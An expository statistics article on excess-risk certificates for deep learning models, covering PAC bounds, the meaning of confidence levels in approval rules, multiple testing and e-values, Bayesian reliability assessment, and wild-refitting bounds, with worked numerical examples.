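# Excess-Risk Certificates for Deep Learning Models in High-Stakes Decisions

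## Risk, excess risk and upper bounds

An excess-risk certificate is a computed upper bound on how much worse a trained model predicts than the best possible predictor would on the same task. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, and under stated assumptions. Statisticians have recently begun to propose such certificates for deep learning models, neural networks with many layers and often millions or billions of adjustable weights. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites misdiagnosis in clinics and fatal failures of self-driving cars as reasons for wanting rigorous checks on these models.

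Whether a certificate can support a decision to use a model depends first on which quantity it bounds. Several quantities have similar names, but their values for the same model can differ several-fold. The theory behind them is older than deep learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the main tools in 1969 and 1970, as Alquier (2021) recounts in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. Leslie Valiant later supplied the usual name for the resulting statements, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds.

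### Loss and risk

A loss assigns a number to a single prediction, with larger numbers for worse predictions. Classification tasks, including yes-or-no questions, usually use the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is the squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. The 0–1 loss counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, so any bound stated in that loss does not distinguish between them either.

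The risk of a model is the average loss that the model, once trained and fixed, will incur on new cases from a stated population. In symbols, with X for the inputs, Y for the outcome, f for the model and ℓ for the loss:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

We can't calculate this population average directly because the population's distribution is unknown, but we can calculate the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n available cases.

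For a model that someone fixed before looking at those cases, the empirical risk is a good guide. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the size of the error: with the 0–1 loss and 10,000 independent cases, the chance that the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than about 1.5 percentage points is at most 1%. Training spoils this. A training procedure picks the model because its loss on those very cases is low, so the same cases flatter it. Alquier shows the simplest repair. If the procedure chose among M candidate models, the margin must cover all M of them at once, and for the 0–1 loss it becomes

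√( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the failure probability, the largest chance that the bound is wrong. With a thousand candidates the margin in the example grows from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

### Irreducible risk and excess risk

Some error remains however well anyone trains a model. Suppose that 20% of the patients who share a certain record return to hospital within a month. The best prediction for all of them is "no", and it will be wrong one time in five. The risk of the best possible predictor is the irreducible risk. The excess risk is whatever the model adds to it, so by definition

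risk = irreducible risk + excess risk

With the squared loss both terms have a concrete meaning. The best predictor is then the regression function, written f⋆, which gives the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, starts from this fact. To see what follows, split the model's error on a case into two pieces:

Y − f(X) = [Y − f⋆(X)] + [f⋆(X) − f(X)]

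The first piece is noise, the distance of this outcome from the average for its inputs. The second is the model's own mistake. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, but noise averages to zero at every input, so the cross term vanishes on average. What remains is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − f⋆(X))²] + E[(f(X) − f⋆(X))²]

The irreducible risk is the variance of the noise, and the excess risk is the mean squared distance between the model and the true regression function. For example, a model might predict patients' blood pressure a year ahead. If individual readings scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the model typically misses the expected value by 3 units, then the irreducible risk is 100, the excess risk is 9 and the risk is 109. This model is close to perfect as measured by excess risk, but its predictions are still off by about 10 units.

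The "best possible" predictor is the best one given the recorded inputs. If a hospital adds an informative blood test to the record, the irreducible risk falls, and an unchanged model that ignores the test then has a larger excess risk. Some authors use a weaker benchmark. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) measures excess risk, or "regret", against the best model within a chosen class, such as all linear formulas. If no linear formula predicts well, a linear model can have almost no regret and still predict much worse than the best possible predictor. The two benchmarks agree only when the class contains the best possible predictor, which Hu and Simchi-Levi assume.

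### What a certificate states

A certificate is a number B, computed from data, together with a guarantee of the form

Pr( R(f) ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − δ

or the same with excess risk in place of R(f). Alquier gives the example of a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

The probability refers to the random draw of the data. The population, the loss, the training procedure, δ and the irreducible risk are fixed before any data arrive. The model depends on the data, so the model, its risk and the bound B are all random. New patients do not enter the probability, because the risk is already an average over them. Wainwright stresses that the risk of the model in hand differs from the average risk over all the models that the procedure might have produced. Cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest in rotation, estimates that average.

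Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, they certify that its error rate on new images is at most 12.4%, with probability at least 95%. They fix the random elements of training, such as the starting weights, in advance. The 95% covers the draw of the labelled images and of a second, unlabelled set, with a failure probability of 2.5% for each.

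Much of the theory of excess risk does not yield certificates in this sense. Alquier distinguishes empirical bounds, which anyone can compute from the data, from oracle bounds, which compare a model's risk with the lowest risk in its class and contain unknown quantities. An example in van der Laan's guide bounds the excess risk of a sparse linear model by a multiple of σ²s·ln(p/δ)/n, where p is the number of inputs, s the number that matter and σ² the noise level. The formula shows how fast the excess risk falls as data accumulate, but a hospital cannot compute a bound from it because s and σ² are unknown in practice. Wainwright designed wild refitting to compute a bound from the data instead. The method retrains a model on its own predictions plus sign-flipped residuals.

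### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a network predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month. It is wrong about 2% of the patients it trained on and would be wrong about 25% of new ones, while the best possible predictor would be wrong about 20%. Three true statements about it sound alike:

- Its excess risk is at most 6 percentage points (the true value is 5).
- Its total risk is at most 27% (the true value is 25%).
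- The gap between its training error and its risk is at most 24 points (the true value is 23).

Adding the training error to a bound on the gap gives a bound on total risk, here 2% + 24% = 26%. The bound on the gap alone is almost useless for judging a model's quality. A model that ignores its inputs and always answers "no" does about as well on new patients as on those in the training data, so its gap is close to zero however often it is wrong.

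If losses cannot be negative, a bound on total risk is also a bound on excess risk. The irreducible risk is then at least zero, so the excess risk cannot be larger than the total risk, and 27% is a valid if crude limit on both. A bound on excess risk, however, limits total risk only when combined with an upper limit on the irreducible risk. If the excess risk is at most 6 points, the total risk could be 6% or far higher, depending on how predictable the outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome, the best predictor is wrong at most half the time, so the irreducible risk is at most 50%, but this only limits the total risk to 56%.

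Specialists also mix up these quantities. The literature review in Hu and Simchi-Levi's 2026 paper describes excess risk as "the gap between empirical performance and population risk", which is the third quantity in the list. The formal definition a few pages later is the standard one, the mean squared distance from the regression function, and the theorems use that definition. "Generalization error" is also ambiguous, since Alquier uses it for total risk and many other authors use it for the gap.

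### The same patients or new ones

Risk is an average over new cases, and "new" can mean two things. Suppose the blood-pressure model was trained on the records of 5,000 patients. In a fixed design, the bound applies to new outcomes for those same records, as if each patient could repeat the year with the same chart and could have a different outcome. In a random design, the bound applies to new patients from the same population.

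Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split the fixed design into the assumptions that the training inputs are not random and that the inputs at prediction time exactly match them. They consider the second the critical one to relax in most realistic prediction problems. For the squared loss, fixed-design excess risk is the mean of (f(x) − f⋆(x))² over the n training inputs, and random-design excess risk is its mean over the whole population of inputs. A flexible model that matched the regression function on all 5,000 training records would have zero fixed-design excess risk, but its random-design excess risk could be of any size because the model could be far from the regression function on other inputs.

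For ordinary least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the average error on new inputs is never lower than the average error on the old ones. They also show that the error on new inputs can be lower in heavily regularised ridge regression, a variant that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. So no fixed correction turns a fixed-design bound into a random-design one.

Wainwright mentions time series and images as problems that naturally suit the fixed design, because their inputs are points in time or positions in a picture. A hospital that wants to screen future patients does not know its inputs in advance. The first wild-refitting bounds held only in the fixed design. *Perturbing the Derivative* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) extended them from squared loss to a wide range of convex losses, but still only in the fixed design. Hu and Simchi-Levi's 2026 paper adds a random-design bound,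 which requires further assumptions about the model class and the distribution of inputs.

### Vacuous bounds and opaque models

An upper bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the limit already known without data. For example, an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a certificate that bounds it at 130% is correct but adds no information. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses the term in this sense.

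The threshold for a non-vacuous bound depends on the loss. Language models usually face a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, so researchers usually compare a bound with the loss from random guessing over the whole vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a best bound of 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, compared with about 18.0 bits for random guessing. The bound is non-vacuous, but a model with a loss that high would be useless, because it would do no better than guessing at random among some 12,000 words or word fragments instead of the full 256,000.

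Classical theory does not meet even that standard for deep networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so with 50,000 training cases the formula above for M candidate models gives a margin of roughly 1,500%. More refined measures of a model class have similar problems. The VC dimension is roughly the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, and Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the resulting bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Many networks fit random labels perfectly, according to *Understanding deep learning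 requires rethinking generalization* (2016), so the measure is near its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial.

Deep networks are often called opaque, a word Hu and Simchi-Levi use for black-box models, whose internal mechanisms researchers do not fully understand. For bounds, the more specific difficulty is that the class of functions such a network can represent is too complex for classical complexity measures to be useful. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points to other bounds that can do better because they depend on how compressible the trained network is, rather than on everything it might have learned. One of them limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with probability at least 95%.

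## What the stated probability means

Göring and colleagues' upper bound of 12.4% on an image classifier's error rate holds with probability at least 95%. That percentage describes the procedure that produced the bound. If a thousand teams each drew their own images from the same population, trained the same kind of network and computed a bound in the same way, on average at least 950 of the bounds would be correct, but no team could tell whether its own was one of them.

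The 95% is the chance that the limit on the network's risk is correct. It is not the chance that this particular network is safe or that its next prediction is right. If the limit is correct, the chance that the network mislabels the next image is at most 12.4%. There is a 5% chance that the limit is wrong, in which case it is wrong for every patient for as long as the hospital uses the model. Nor does δ restrict how far the true risk can lie above a wrong limit.

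Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, use a guarantee of this form to choose settings for trained models, such as how confident a classifier must be before it acts without a human. The guarantee makes it rare to choose a setting whose average loss exceeds the limit. They point out that the chosen setting may not be the best, that failures can still happen, and that performance may vary across conditions.

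### The approval rule

Suppose a regulator sets a limit L on risk and approves a model if its certificate B is at most L. Call a model bad if its true risk R is above L. If the regulator approves a bad model, then B ≤ L < R, so the bound must have failed, and bounds fail with probability at most δ. Hence

Pr( approve and R > L ) ≤ Pr( B < R ) ≤ δ

The argument doesn't depend on where the model came from or how good such models usually are. This is its main attraction, but it also makes the result easy to overinterpret. The rule limits how often a bad model is approved, which is different from limiting the share of approved models that are bad.

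Suppose a regulator tests each of 1,000 models on fresh cases with δ = 5%, and 900 of the models are bad. Because the developers finished their models before the regulator drew the test cases, each bad model has at most a 5% chance of passing, so up to 45 of them pass on average. If 45 bad models and half of the 100 good ones pass, the regulator approves 95 models, and 47% of those approvals are wrong.

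The figure of 45 is a worst case, which arises only if the bad models are just above the limit. Suppose δ is 5%, the limit is an error rate of 1%, and a model passes if it makes no errors on 299 cases. A model with a 1% error rate passes about 5% of the time, but one with a 2% error rate passes only 0.24% of the time. If all 900 bad models had a 2% error rate, about two would pass, and about 4% of the approvals would be wrong. The share of wrong approvals also depends on the mix of submissions. With 100 bad models and 900 good ones, and δ still 5%, at most 5 bad models would pass on average alongside 450 good ones, so about 1% of the approvals would be wrong.

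A regulator who wants to promise that at most 5% of approved models are bad therefore needs more than the stated probability. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) discusses a similar promise about scientific studies, that among all findings with a reported error probability of 5% or less, at most 5% are errors. When the error probabilities are calculated from each study's own data, this promise is correct only if one fully trusts a prior, a probability distribution describing what was likely before the data came in.

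If the regulator can judge many models together, it can use procedures described by Farzaneh and Simeone to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad models among those selected, without a prior. The best known, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applies a stricter standard when few candidates pass. If 50 of 1,000 models pass and the target share is 5%, each of the 50 must have passed at δ = 5% × 50/1,000 = 0.25%. The guarantee limits the average share of bad models over a batch but does not give a probability for any one model.

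### Certifying several models

Developers often train many models and submit one. Suppose a company certifies 20 models at δ = 5% each, and the bounds fail independently at exactly that rate. All 20 hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

The company will probably pick the model with the lowest bound, which makes it more likely to pick one whose bound has failed by being too low. In the extreme case where all 20 models have the same true risk, the lowest bound is too low whenever any of the 20 bounds has failed. The certificate on the chosen model is then wrong 64% of the time, instead of the stated 5% that would apply if the company picked a model at random.

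Farzaneh and Simeone show a related effect on real data with logistic regression, a simple classifier. They wanted a setting with a risk of at most 0.2 and accepted a 10% chance of missing that target. When they picked the setting with the lowest error on a calibration set, they missed the target substantially more than 10% of the time. A rule that allowed for the uncertainty in all the estimates missed it no more than 10% of the time.

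The standard fix is to certify each of m models at δ/m. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so with 20 models at 0.25% each, the chance of any failure is at most 5%. The number of candidates, M, appears in the previous section's formula for the same reason. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, which is useful because a company will usually test all its models on the same cases. With 10,000 test cases, the correction increases the Hoeffding margin only modestly, from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Determining m is harder, because it has to include every model that the company might have submitted, including those it discarded, and an outside reviewer may have no way to check it.

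### Choosing δ after seeing the results

The same problem can arise with a single model if someone chooses δ after seeing the result. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the bound at 95% confidence is 10.4%. The company recomputes it at 90% confidence, gets 9.9%, and reports that instead. A company that routinely does this has up to a 10% chance of getting a model that exceeds the limit approved, and it cannot claim 5% even when the 95% bound was low enough. If it will accept any confidence level, the margin added to the estimate shrinks to nothing, and a model just above the limit passes about half the time.

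There can be good reasons to revise δ. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a change in how serious a false positive would be and unexpectedly strong evidence. Classical tests don't allow revising δ for either reason.

Grünwald calculates what goes wrong, using vaccination policy as the example. The arithmetic carries over to a health service that can reject a model, use it in one hospital, use it across a region or use it nationwide. If the model is bad, these options cost 0, 20, 100 and 500, and the service wants the average cost of a bad model to be at most 1. It computes a p-value, the smallest δ at which the test would still approve the model. A natural rule is to take the boldest option whose cost, multiplied by the p-value, is at most 1. A p-value of 5% then permits one hospital, 1% a region and 0.2% the whole country. For a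 model exactly at the limit, an exact p-value falls below 5% with probability 5%, below 1% with probability 1%, and so on. The average cost is therefore

(0.05 − 0.01) × 20 + (0.01 − 0.002) × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6

or more than twice what the service wanted to allow. If the results also influence which options officials consider, the average rises to 3 in Grünwald's example, and with more options it can grow without limit.

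Grünwald's remedy is the e-value, a non-negative number S that is computed from the data and averages at most 1 if the model is bad. The service now takes the boldest option whose cost is at most S. However the officials arrived at their list of options, the cost of a bad model never exceeds S, so on average it is at most 1. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) gives the corresponding guarantee for an error level that may depend on the data, here written δ̂:

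E[ 1{S ≥ 1/δ̂} / δ̂ ] ≤ E[S] ≤ 1

The numerator is 1 if the regulator approves the bad model and 0 otherwise, so a wrong approval counts as 100 at a claimed level of 1% and as 20 at 5%. The paper extends the guarantee to several hypotheses at once. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the level can depend on the data, any rule that cannot be improved on must use e-values.

This freedom makes the results less precise. For the mean of normally distributed data, Grünwald finds that a 95% interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one. The guarantee also does not ensure that at most 1% of the models approved at a claimed 1% are bad, which many readers would want. According to *Axioms for validity* (2026), statisticians have not settled which guarantee is right. One alternative requires only that the chance of a wrong approval be no higher than the average level claimed.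 If a certificate's proof takes δ as given, it is safest to write δ down before computing anything.

### The risk of this model and the average risk

Cross-validation estimates the average risk over possible training sets rather than the instance-wise risk, Wainwright's term for the risk of the particular model in hand. The difference can matter when deciding whether to approve a model. Suppose a training procedure produces a model with a 2% error rate nine times in ten and one with a 22% error rate otherwise. The average error rate is 4%, but a hospital using the worse model would face an error rate of 22%.

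Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, study a correct linear model with normally distributed noise, fitted by least squares. They prove that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the estimate depends only on the residuals, and in this setting coefficients and residuals are independent. Analysts would therefore learn as much about their own model's error by running cross-validation on someone else's data with the same inputs and fresh outcomes. The theorem covers only least squares, and the distinction between a fitted model's error and the average error across training sets stops mattering when the cases far outnumber the coefficients. Deep networks often have more weights than training cases, so there is no obvious reason to assume that the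 distinction is harmless for them.

Confidence intervals from cross-validation can also miss the true error more often than they are designed to. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, Bates and colleagues found that intervals designed to miss it 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, so the measured errors are correlated, and the usual formula understates their variance.

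In *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a newer method that estimates the performance of the specific trained model. They train a model on part of the data, test it on the rest, and use results from other random splits to make the estimate more precise. Their 95% intervals covered the true value in 89% to 95% of simulations with numerical outcomes and in 85% to 93% with yes-or-no outcomes. A certificate has to hold at least as often as stated, so this coverage is too low for one, though it may be good enough for comparing models.

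### A probability about this model

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that this particular model meets the limit. It requires someone to write down a prior for the model's risk before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results into a posterior distribution.

Suppose a model makes no errors on 1,000 fresh cases. The classical 95% limit is the error rate p at which so clean a result would have a 5% chance:

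(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.299%

With a uniform prior, which treats all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior probability of an error rate above p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰¹. Setting this to 5% also gives p = 0.299%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same near-match for self-driving cars, where the two methods differ by one mile of test driving.

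The numbers agree, but Zhao and colleagues stress that they mean very different things. In the classical reading, if the error rate were above 0.3%, a result this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian reading, the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, given the result and the prior.

The agreement does not hold for other priors. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, lowers the limit to about 0.19%. A pessimistic prior has a larger effect. Suppose the regulator knows from experience that nine in ten submitted models have an error rate of 0.4% and the rest have one of 0.1%. A model of the worse kind gets through 1,000 cases without an error 1.8% of the time, and one of the better kind 36.8% of the time. Of all submitted models, then, 1.6% are of the worse kind and make no errors, and 3.7% are of the better kind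 and make none. A model with no errors therefore still has a 31% chance of being over a limit of 0.3%, compared with 5% under the uniform prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who has to state a complete prior may well add unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to them when the tests may show no failures. They instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability researchers had previously applied to systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that belief, and the assessor reports the least favourable answer that any of them gives.

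For a test of n cases without failure, the worst prior is simple. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the risk is at most ε, and let p be the larger limit that the assessor wants to establish. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remainder at the edge of p, where a bad model has the best chance of passing. The posterior confidence that the risk is within p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

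If p = 0.3% and ε = 0.01%, an assessor who was 90% confident before testing that the model's error rate was at most ε can be at least 99.4% confident, after 1,000 cases with no errors, that the rate is at most p. That lower bound falls to 67% if the assessor started with only 10% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million with only 10% prior confidence. A conservative analysis can therefore require less testing than a classical one if the prior belief is strong and no deaths occur. After failures, it requires much more. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires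 about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how many more failure-free demands are needed to reach a confidence target without a complete prior. One of their targets is 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, reaching this target takes 4,602 demands without failure. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst about everything else. Across their targets and choices of range, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 52,000 demands.

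With some partial beliefs, an assessor who sees a single failure can never support the claim, however many successes follow. An obvious objection is that this is too conservative, but Salako and Muhammad call that reaction misguided. They argue that the result only reflects how little the assessor was prepared to assert, and that the remedy is evidence for a stronger belief. Their reply is logically sound, but the assessor still has to find that evidence, and they accept that the best way to turn varied evidence into partial beliefs is an open question.

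Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one quantity, such as the expected failure rate, can give over-optimistic answers about another, such as the confidence that the rate is below a limit. A conservative prior also doesn't make the other assumptions conservative. The calculations above treat cases as independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

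The most serious question for deep learning is what would justify a high θ. Zhao and colleagues would justify it mainly with simple safety systems around the learned component, such as a monitor that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. They also suggest using the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. If a diagnostic network has no such monitor, the assessor must rely mostly on that record, which is the base rate that the approval rule does not use.

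## Bounding excess risk by refitting the model

Nobody can compute a model's excess risk directly, because the regression function f⋆ is unknown. Wild refitting instead creates a second prediction problem with a known answer. The analyst treats the trained model's predictions as the truth, adds artificial noise to them and trains a new model on the result. The more closely the new model fits the artificial noise, the more real noise the original model has probably fitted. The method uses only the training data, so a developer need not hold back cases for testing.

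### Optimism

Write each training outcome as yᵢ = f⋆(xᵢ) + wᵢ, where wᵢ is noise, and keep the inputs fixed. Wainwright defines the optimism of a trained model f as

Opt = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))

This is large if the model tends to be too high where the noise was positive and too low where it was negative. For a model that someone fixed before seeing the outcomes, it averages zero. Expanding the squares gives an exact identity:

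excess risk = empirical excess risk + 2 × Opt

The empirical excess risk is the training error of f minus the training error of f⋆. If a model reproduces every training outcome exactly and the noise has variance 100, the model's training error is 0 and that of f⋆ is 100, so the empirical excess risk is −100. The model differs from f⋆ by the noise in every case, so its optimism is 100. The identity gives −100 + 2 × 100 = 100, which matches the mean squared distance between the model and f⋆.

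Both terms on the right contain f⋆, but the first is often easy to bound. If the model class contains f⋆ and training finds the lowest training error in the class, then f cannot have a higher training error than f⋆. The empirical excess risk is therefore at most zero, and the excess risk is at most 2 × Opt. The remaining step is to find an upper bound on the optimism.

### The refitting steps

Wild refitting estimates the optimism in five steps:

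1. Compute the residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ).
2. Toss a fair coin for each case to get a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1.
3. Choose a noise scale ρ and create new outcomes f(xᵢ) + ρεᵢeᵢ.
4. Run the same training procedure on the old inputs and the new outcomes to get a second model, g.
5. Compute the wild optimism, (1/n) Σ εᵢeᵢ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)).

The last formula has the same form as the true optimism, but the analyst knows every quantity in it. Because each residual stays with its own case, the method can handle noise that is larger for some patients than for others. Its name comes from the wild bootstrap, an older resampling method that also flips signs at random. Wainwright's guarantee holds for a single draw of the signs, whereas a bootstrap typically needs many refits. The failure probability accounts for the random draw, so the guarantee is lost if the analyst redraws the signs until the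 bound looks good.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the model is a linear formula with 450 coefficients, fitted by least squares to the 5,000 records, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Standard theory gives an excess risk of about 100 × 450/5,000 = 9, as before, and the optimism is also about 9. The model fits some of the noise, so the average squared residual is about 91 instead of 100. The wild optimism is therefore about 0.09 × 91 = 8.2 with ρ = 1, slightly below the true value of about 9, and about 9.4 with ρ = 1.15, slightly above it.

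### Wainwright's guarantee

A good estimate is not yet a certificate. Wainwright's first theorem turns the wild optimism into an upper bound. Let f† be the model that the same procedure would produce from noise-free outcomes, and let r be any number at least as large as the distance between f and f†. (Distances here are root-mean-square differences over the training inputs.) Choose ρ so that the refit g is at a distance of exactly 2r from f. If the noise is independent across cases and symmetric around zero, then for any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t²),

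Opt ≤ wild optimism + H + A

The deviation term H allows for chance:

H = (3r + distance from f† to f⋆) × 2t × max|wᵢ| / √n

The pilot error A allows for the difference between residuals and true noise. It is the largest value that

(1/n) Σ εᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)) (h(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

can take for any function h in the model class within a distance 2r of f. Since it contains f⋆, no one can compute it. Wainwright expects it to be smaller than the wild optimism as long as the model's own errors are smaller than the noise. The theorem also allows the analyst to take the residuals from a separate "pilot" model, which may be closer to f⋆.

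A single refit is enough because of what exact training does. Minimising the squared error on the new outcomes amounts to minimising

½ (distance from f)² − ρ × (correlation with the artificial noise)

where "correlation" means the average product in step 5. So among all functions in the class at the same distance from f, the refit is the one that follows the artificial noise most closely. Classical theory needs a complexity measure to limit how closely any function in the class could do so, and here the training procedure finds the answer by itself.

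In the blood-pressure example, suppose the analyst somehow knows that r = 3 and that the largest noise value is 40 units, roughly what a normal distribution gives for 5,000 readings. For 95% confidence, t is 2.09. Putting the refit at a distance of 6 requires a ρ of about 2.1, which makes the wild optimism 17. H is 21 and A is about 5. The bound on the excess risk is twice the total, or about 88, while the true value is 9. Almost half of the bound comes from H, which shrinks only as 1/√n. Reducing H's contribution to 9 would take about 112,000 records.

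### Finding the radius

In practice the analyst does not know r, because f† is unknown as well. Wainwright's second theorem bounds it from the refits themselves. It adds a condition called firm non-expansiveness, which implies that a change in the outcomes never moves the fitted model by more than the size of the change. Least squares over a convex class always has this property. (A class is convex if averaging any two of its functions gives another function in the class.) Leaving out deviation and pilot terms, the result for convex classes is that, for any ρ,

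r ≤ max( d, 2 × wild optimism / d )

where d is the distance between the refit and f. As ρ increases, d grows and the second expression falls, so the analyst increases ρ until the two are equal. This takes several refits instead of one.

In the blood-pressure example, the two expressions are equal at ρ = 2, which gives r ≤ 5.7 instead of the true 3. With that radius, the first theorem bounds the excess risk at about 167, which is more than the model's total risk of 109. This is an ordinary linear model that satisfies the main conditions, so the looseness comes from the theorems' constants rather than anything specific to deep learning.

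### Tests on images

Wainwright's experiments use the wild optimism in a less demanding way, to estimate the error and choose settings. One experiment sought to recover the three-dimensional movement of 41 markers on a person over 238 frames of simulated camera data. A setting in the method controls how complex the recovered movement may be. Too high a value made the figure spin wildly, and too low a value shrank it. Wild refitting with ρ = 1.2 picked a value of about 330 from a range of 200 to 900, and the recovered movement looked right.

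The tests closest to deep learning concern image denoising. Wainwright added noise to photographs, including one of 512 × 512 pixels, and restored them with a method that uses a deep network to model natural images. With normally distributed noise, setting ρ = 1.15 kept the estimate above the true error, and the smoothing level chosen using the estimate was as good as the best one. With heavier-tailed noise, ρ had to be 1.30. At ρ = 1.0 the estimate was far too low, and for some smoothing levels it was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. With much stronger noise in one band of the picture, ρ = 1.30 again gave an upper bound, but the chosen smoothing level was not quite the best.

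These results support the basic idea but are limited evidence about certifying networks. The network had already learned from a large image collection, and refitting meant rerunning the restoration on one picture rather than retraining the network. Wainwright also had the clean picture, which showed which ρ was large enough. An analyst with real data would have to rely on the second theorem or guess. A guess of 1.15 would have worked for one kind of noise but was not shown to be enough for the other two.

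### Other losses and lopsided noise

Flipping signs at random produces symmetric noise, but real noise is often lopsided. Hospital costs, for example, are usually a little below their expected value and occasionally far above it. Wainwright notes that the bounds still hold for such noise with a constant about twice as large. In *Perturbing the Derivative*, Hu and Simchi-Levi instead refit the model twice, once with the artificial noise added and once with it subtracted, because the model's response to one does not determine its response to the other.

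They also extend the method beyond squared loss. They perturb the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction and solve for the outcome that would produce the perturbed derivative. With squared loss, the derivative is proportional to the residual, so this gives Wainwright's new outcomes, apart from the scaling of ρ. The loss has to be smooth and strongly convex, meaning its curvature lies between two positive numbers, α and β. The limit on the excess risk is then multiplied by β/α.

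That factor can be large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, meets the theorems' conditions if predicted probabilities cannot come too close to 0 or 1. With probabilities between 1% and 99%, β/α is about 25 if the model's output is the log-odds, and about 9,800 if it is the probability itself. The artificial outcomes also need not be 0 or 1. If a model gives a patient a 90% chance of readmission and the patient is not readmitted, then with ρ = 1 the artificial outcome is either 2.7 or −0.9 readmissions, and the training software has to accept such values. The 0–1 loss is neither smooth nor convex, so these theorems do not bound an error rate.

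*Wild Refitting for Model-Free Excess Risk Evaluation of Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives another version of the bound, which covers Bregman losses, a family that includes squared loss and some measures of distance between probabilities. This version bounds the excess risk by the model's whole training error plus the optimism terms. In the blood-pressure example, the training error alone is ten times the excess risk.

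### Small refits and new patients

Retraining a large network even once may take as much computation as training it did. In their March 2026 paper, Hu and Simchi-Levi replace the full refits with K rounds of small ones. In each round, they draw a random subsample of m = n^β cases, with β between 0 and 1, and refit twice, once with the artificial noise added and once with it subtracted. They average the wild optimisms over the rounds. With a billion cases, β = 0.6 and K = 30, the 60 refits use 15 million cases in total, or 1.5% of the data. With 4,000 cases, they use 8,640, more than the 8,000 that two full refits would use. Tuning ρ takes additional refits.

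The same paper contains the random-design bound, which applies to new patients. For a single input between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − 6δ,

excess risk ≤ 4c × (W + V + D + S) + N

Here c is the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of the inputs, W is the average over the rounds of the sum of the two wild optimisms, and V is the pilot error. If the noise never exceeds τ in size, the other terms inside the brackets are

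D = 10√2 × rτ √(ln(1/δ)) / √n

S = 32rτ √(ln(K/δ)) / √K

D is a deviation term like Wainwright's, and S accounts for the use of subsamples. N accounts for the step from old inputs to new ones. N shrinks as n grows, but it contains a constant that the theorem does not specify, so a user cannot compute the whole bound without working through the proof.

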